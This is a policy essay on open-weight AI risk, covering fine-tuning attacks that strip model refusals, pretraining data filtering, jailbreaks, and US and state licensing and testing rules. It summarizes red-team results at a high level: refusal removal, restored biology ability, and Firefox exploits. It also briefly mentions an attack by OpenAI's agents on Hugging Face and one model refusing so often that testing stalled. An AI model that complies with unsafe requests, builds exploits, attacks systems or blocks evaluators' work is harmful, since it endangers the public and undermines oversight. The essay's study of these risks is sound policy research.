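Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. The test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and more than $1 million of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and on hacking contests. The retrained model beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by a single point. OpenAI had already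 judged that o3 fell short of its "High" danger level, so it went ahead with the release.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. It also estimated that some attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A stronger safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns what it would otherwise have to refuse to reveal. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models. One filter searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats and removed the 8 to 9 percent that contained at least two. Another sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtered models knew much less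 about dangerous biology and did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. An attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defense the team tried.

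*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50. The paper also reports its own experiment on models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and left their other predictions almost unchanged. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing sequences then restored this ability for $47 to $79 of computing.

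The low price assumes that the attacker has the right data and knows how to train a model. That is a fair assumption for virus sequences, which are in public databases, but less so for the practical laboratory knowledge that an amateur would lack. Filtering may therefore protect against amateurs better than the price suggests, though it won't stop a capable group.

Many open-weight models need little tampering to help with dangerous tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a browser's software. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or sensitive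 biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The same article reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix those models for all users at once, whereas Z.ai can fix only the copy of its own model that it hosts.

In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, included a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Developers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

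### How far open models trail

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that scores about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI gave each model 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran longer tests on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

| Source | What it measured | Lag | Date |
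|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | July 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Public tests probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't train on. CAISI's results fit that pattern. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public software test, and Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 61.

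Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the best American models most in the hardest attacks. The UK and US governments' AI institutes tested it jointly in July for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated corporate network, where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so in 20. Still, it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

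Release dates also understate the gap, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese labs keep up largely because American labs spend months on testing before a release. If that is right, longer testing shortens the time defenders have with a closed model before an open model matches it. For example, if defenders get a closed model in January and an open model matches it in July, they have six months to prepare. Holding the closed model back until April for testing would leave them three. A lab can avoid this by giving defenders early access while it tests.

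If labs agreed to a pause, open-weight models would have much the same effect as a lab that refused to join. They would make the pause easier to defend in court but less useful.

### What a release adds

The danger of releasing a model depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, so even a model capable of serious harm may add little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not raise gpt-oss to the High danger level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

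The result depends on which models are compared and how they are tested. OpenAI didn't retrain the other open models as it had retrained its own, so it underestimated what they could do and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Comparing an open model with closed ones can instead understate what the open model adds. CAISI measured the American models with some of their safeguards off. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards can't use the closed models' full capabilities, so the best model available to them may be an open one that trails the closed frontier by six months. An open release that only matches the best closed models could then add a great deal of risk.

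Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus by half a percentage point, each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but together the releases would have added five points. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of this effect. A regulator who considers only the risk each release adds will have no clear point at which to start blocking them, while one who considers only the total risk will block releases that add none.

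Foreign models make it harder to justify restricting American open-weight models. While Kimi K3 is available to download, an American open model of the same ability adds almost no risk, and forbidding it would leave customers with one fewer supplier. This argument weakens as the American model pulls ahead of the best foreign one. Chinese developers can also point to American releases, and if each country treats the other's latest model as the baseline, both can keep justifying new releases.

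Biology is the worst case. A lag of four to seven months may be long enough to repair software, but Amodei argued in July that a defense against an engineered pandemic virus would take years to develop even if everything went well.

### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and said it would publish the weights on July 27. The model ranked above Opus 4.8 in a general comparison by the evaluator Arena and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

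On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". It argued that open models lower costs, keep customers from being locked in and let many teams find flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at launch. By August 3 there were more than 270, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

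Amodei replied on July 27, in a statement of Anthropic's position, that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He called harmless open models a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using them would mostly protect American AI companies, since criminals would ignore the ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

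The letter's supporters had a good example in Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought people drew too much from this, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The case shows that an open model can help a defender in an emergency, but it is little evidence of whether the same is true in biology.

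Others thought Anthropic was protecting its business. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the companies they are supposed to restrain. He compared mandatory tests to a generic-drug approval process that brand-name companies had designed to be too expensive for their competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but thought limits on access might favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

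The exemption for less capable models would cover most start-ups, but not a company like Moonshot, which is close to the frontier and gives its weights away. If a test includes what an attacker could do after retraining a model, an open model may fail a test that an equally capable closed one passes. Anthropic would profit from that. But the difference is real, and a rule that ignored retraining would be more lenient on open models than the evidence justifies. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell the computing that open models run on.

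*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. It was relying more on limits on government purchases. The administration's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones, though it hadn't published the terms. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

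### Between open and closed

A developer can sell access to a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited eleven days to publish Kimi K3's weights, which gave the British and American institutes time to report, on July 23, that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. But neither institute's report could delay the weights. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which beat two leading American models on one hacking test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held back the weights while it finished its safety work.

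A delay can't make the safeguards permanent, so its main use is to give defenders time to prepare. It would work best if it lasted until they finished, which in the Firefox case means until users have the fixes. That protection would be worth making customers wait a little longer for a cheap alternative. For a model that makes pathogens easier to build, no reasonable delay would be enough.

The second possibility is to test models above a certain level of ability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would reserve the most intensive tests, outside audits and monitoring for open models that exceed the closed frontier. It would also have developers retest after a material change, such as new tools or training data. This spares most developers the heaviest requirements, but an open model slightly below the closed frontier also needs serious testing if it is the best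 model attackers can use without safeguards.

A fixed threshold also covers smaller companies over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics processor matched the frontier within a year. A rule that applied to four labs this year could soon apply to hundreds of developers. Regulators could raise the threshold once the ability it covers is widespread, or keep it because the danger remains. Judging models by the risk they add favors raising it, unless the added risks are large or accumulate.

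American rules wouldn't bind Moonshot in China. Amodei thinks tests would have to be global to work, and hopes China's own fear of biological weapons would make limited cooperation possible. American courts haven't settled whether publishing weights counts as speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

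A lab could publish a model without its virology abilities and offer the complete version to vetted vaccine researchers through its own servers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to do this by adding modules to a model during training and steering particular subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, into them. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject and left its other abilities largely intact. As with filtered models, an attacker with the right data could probably retrain the public version to restore the missing ability.

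Modules would preserve most competition, because few customers need virology. Cybersecurity is harder, because the companies that most need those capabilities may compete with the lab that grants access. They would need a way to appeal to an outside body, as would a lab that a cloud company refuses to serve.

Each lab would have to adopt these measures separately. If OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed not to publish the weights of models above a certain capability level, a court would probably treat the agreement as an output restriction, because open weights limit what the labs can charge for their closed models.

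## Licensing and mandatory testing

A government could forbid any company to release a model above a certain capability level until the model passes a test. If OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed on the same rule among themselves, they would risk violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Government licensing avoids that problem, but it can still protect the leading labs from competition, because a newcomer that can't get a permit can't sell a model above that level.

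### Four kinds of rule

People use "licensing" for rules of very different strength.

| Rule | What the lab must do | What it could prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Publish its safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents | Quiet cuts to safety work | A dangerous model whose developer describes it honestly |
| Mandatory test | Let an outside evaluator or agency examine the model | Dangers that the lab overlooked or played down | A release that goes ahead despite a bad result |
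| Release permit | Wait for approval before selling or publishing the model | Misuse by customers | Theft, accidents and abuse inside the lab |
| Training permit | Wait for approval before building the model | The existence of a dangerous model | Small models and foreign ones |

The model behind the attack on Hugging Face was a research model, so a release permit would probably not have prevented the attack. Nor would a release permit stop executives from using an unreleased model to gain power. It could also encourage labs to keep strong models in-house for longer. James Sanders raised this concern about an American review plan in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A training permit would deal with both the research models and the executives, but the regulator would have to decide before there was a model to test. It could check the lab's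 security and previous model but would have to guess the rest.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require testing but not permits. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would give the federal government access to the most capable models but no power to stop their release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would send guidance that the developer could ignore. The tests would still put some pressure on labs, because a lab that ignored a warning and then caused a disaster would have a hard time defending itself in court.

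### What a rule costs a newcomer

If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year in evaluators, lawyers and reports, a company with $10 million in revenue spends 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent.

If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing, and a company just above the threshold pays 0.4 percent of its revenue. But a lab with $2 billion from investors and no product would also pay nothing, although it could train a model as dangerous as any other lab's.

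The $2 million cost would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and would hardly deter anyone who could afford the run. Serious protection against foreign spies would cost far more than paperwork, so security rules are more likely to keep a company out.

Delay hurts newcomers more than paperwork does. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would spend half its money during a 90-day review of its first model, or a sixth during a 30-day review. An established lab would go on selling its current model throughout.

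Giving officials discretion also puts start-ups at a disadvantage, though this effect is harder to measure. If officials can refuse a model for reasons they don't have to state in advance, an investor can't tell whether a start-up will ever be able to sell its product. An established lab has a Washington office and a record with the regulator, and can survive one refusal.

The leading labs can also influence the content of the rules. California's law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and existing companies largely decide what those are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had advised the drafters each time.

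Mandatory tests can create a queue as well. An earlier version of California's bill delayed compulsory audits until 2030 so that the supply of AI auditors could grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If only three evaluators were qualified and the four largest labs had booked them all, a fifth lab would have to wait even though no one had turned it down.

### Where the thresholds lie

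California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on the risks of models they use internally, which a release permit would not cover.

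New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version uses California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2 percent of that revenue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

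The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| Rule | Coverage | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
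| RAISE Act | Same revenue line for the full duties | None |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or any general-purpose model the Commission designates | Can restrict or recall a model |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Could block a release |

CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that put about eighteen models above 10²⁵ operations but only three above 10²⁶. Labs rarely publish their training compute, so the real counts are probably higher.

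Europe can also designate a smaller model that seems dangerous. California considered and then dropped a weaker version of this power, which would have let its attorney general propose covering small developers but required a new law to cover them. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom had already warned in 2024, when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security."

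De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that developers can also escape rules based on compute thresholds by keeping a training run just under the threshold. SB 53 closes one loophole by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers weapons, unsupervised crimes by AI and loss of control, excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does little about officials who use AI to concentrate power, whatever the compute threshold.

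### Testing on the aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed treating frontier models like airplanes, with compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An agency or private evaluators under government inspection would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

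The detailed plan that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is less strict than the aircraft comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airline can fly its new plane, but under one of Anthropic's options, a lab could release its model unless the agency found one of four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own judgment of the danger, and might have to ask a court to impose the remedy.

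These limits help newcomers, because releases don't have to wait in a queue and officials have few ways to favor one lab over another. But safety then depends on the evaluator. If it misses a danger, the agency can do nothing until the developer breaks some other rule. Anthropic worries that labs would choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random. That would also solve part of the booking problem, since no lab could reserve the best evaluators.

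OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The evaluator in that plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which adds that most of what such a system needs does not yet exist.

Amodei also makes one of the better arguments for caution. He says that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own list in a week, but Congress can't change a law that quickly. His November outline, which includes waiting periods and a power to block training, would be even harder to correct.

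### The American controls of 2026

While Congress debated, President Trump signed an order on June 2 inviting labs to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before other partners got them. The NSA's director would decide which models the order covered, using a classified test of hacking ability, and officials would help choose the partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw it. The final order stated that it was not intended to create a mandatory license.

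On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Amazon develops competing models, so a competitor's test led to the withdrawal of two products, though Amazon also owned part of Anthropic and stood to lose from the withdrawal.

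OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 later that month. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in a letter of June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. Mythos came back only for American organizations. On July 8, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

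In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early, and when everyone else may have it. In his view, the order stopped being voluntary once the government showed what it could do to a lab that displeased it. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

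A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be formally correct, since export controls restrict foreigners' access and no statute requires a permit to sell a model to Americans. In practice, OpenAI acted as if it needed a permit, delaying its launch at the government's request and waiting for a signal before going further.

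### Who gains when the criteria are secret

The administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, on Lawfare, which models the framework covered and who had seen it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applied to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempted American open-weight models. It would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta.

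The framework therefore favors the companies just outside it, which can release when they like while the three leaders wait. A competition authority might even welcome this, because it helps the laggards catch up. But if the standard for "state-of-the-art" is vague, officials can also exempt a friend's model by deciding that it falls short. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. Outsiders would not know the standard, so they could not show that officials had misapplied it.

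Companies on the approved list also benefit. According to De Mooy, about 100 organizations had early access in August, and there were no published criteria for joining. A bank on the list can fix its software before a competing bank has seen the model. Researchers and small firms have little chance of negotiating a place on it.

The leading labs gained little in June. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Industry representatives wanted a formal process but feared that pressing for one might prompt the White House to impose export controls. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could help Chinese developers, who don't need US government approval.

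Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test is easier to train for and might help attackers. But the government has long published the general thresholds for its export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, while classifying how it assesses products. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with written reasons, a right of appeal, and automatic permission to release if the government misses a fixed deadline.

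### What drug approval did to safety and entry

Drug approval offers evidence on both the deadline and the cost to newcomers. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States.

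Automatic permission after a deadline did not prevent Kelsey, a careful regulator, from stopping a dangerous product, because she could restart the review period when evidence was missing. An AI law with the same default would need to give its agency the same power, perhaps with a limit on how often the agency could use it.

In 1962 Congress went further, requiring the FDA to explicitly approve every new drug and companies to prove that their drugs worked as well as that they were safe. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the new law, though the decline had begun earlier and also occurred in other countries. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies, while the largest companies gained sales because they faced less competition.

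The 1962 law had benefits, because taking a useless drug instead of an effective one can harm a patient. But the thalidomide decision was made under the earlier, lighter rule, and the evidence on small companies is about the heavier rule that replaced it. For AI, this favors tests that look only for specific dangers, as Anthropic's four categories do, over a judgment that a model is good enough to sell. Speed also matters more for AI, because a frontier model is out of date in a year. Amodei puts the typical path through drug regulation at seven or eight years, which he considers too slow even for drugs.

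### The charge of capture

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that hurt start-ups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation the next month in defense of open models. When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted more such accusations.

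Anthropic replies that the strict duties would fall on the leading companies, including Anthropic. Its proposal exempts any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, so a start-up would have no duties until it became a very large business. Sacks's charge is therefore weak when applied to start-ups below those thresholds.

This argument is stronger as a claim about Anthropic's closest rivals. Suppose Anthropic already spends $50 million a year on the tests that a law would require, and a rival spends $10 million. The law would then cost Anthropic nothing extra and the rival $40 million a year. But if the rival has $10 billion in annual revenue, that is only 0.4 percent of it, which won't decide who leads the industry. A release permit could matter much more if the regulator already knew Anthropic's methods and approved its models faster.

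The labs' lobbying is mixed evidence for the theory that incumbents seek strict rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, but the next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to companies like them. If strict rules reliably protected incumbents, more incumbents would want them. Lawmakers in California and New York also dropped compulsory outside audits after industry opposition, though Illinois's SB 315 requires them. No later state bill in CSIS's comparison kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. So far the big companies' influence has mostly made the rules lighter.

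The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what that kind of capture can lead to. Although the plane needed a license, Boeing still hurried to sell it against a new Airbus, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them. One reason may be that large customers ask small suppliers for the same paperwork the law requires of big ones. Start-ups can also be harmed by rules that don't apply to them. When Fable went offline in June, companies that had built products on it lost their supplier without warning, and no size threshold could have prevented that.
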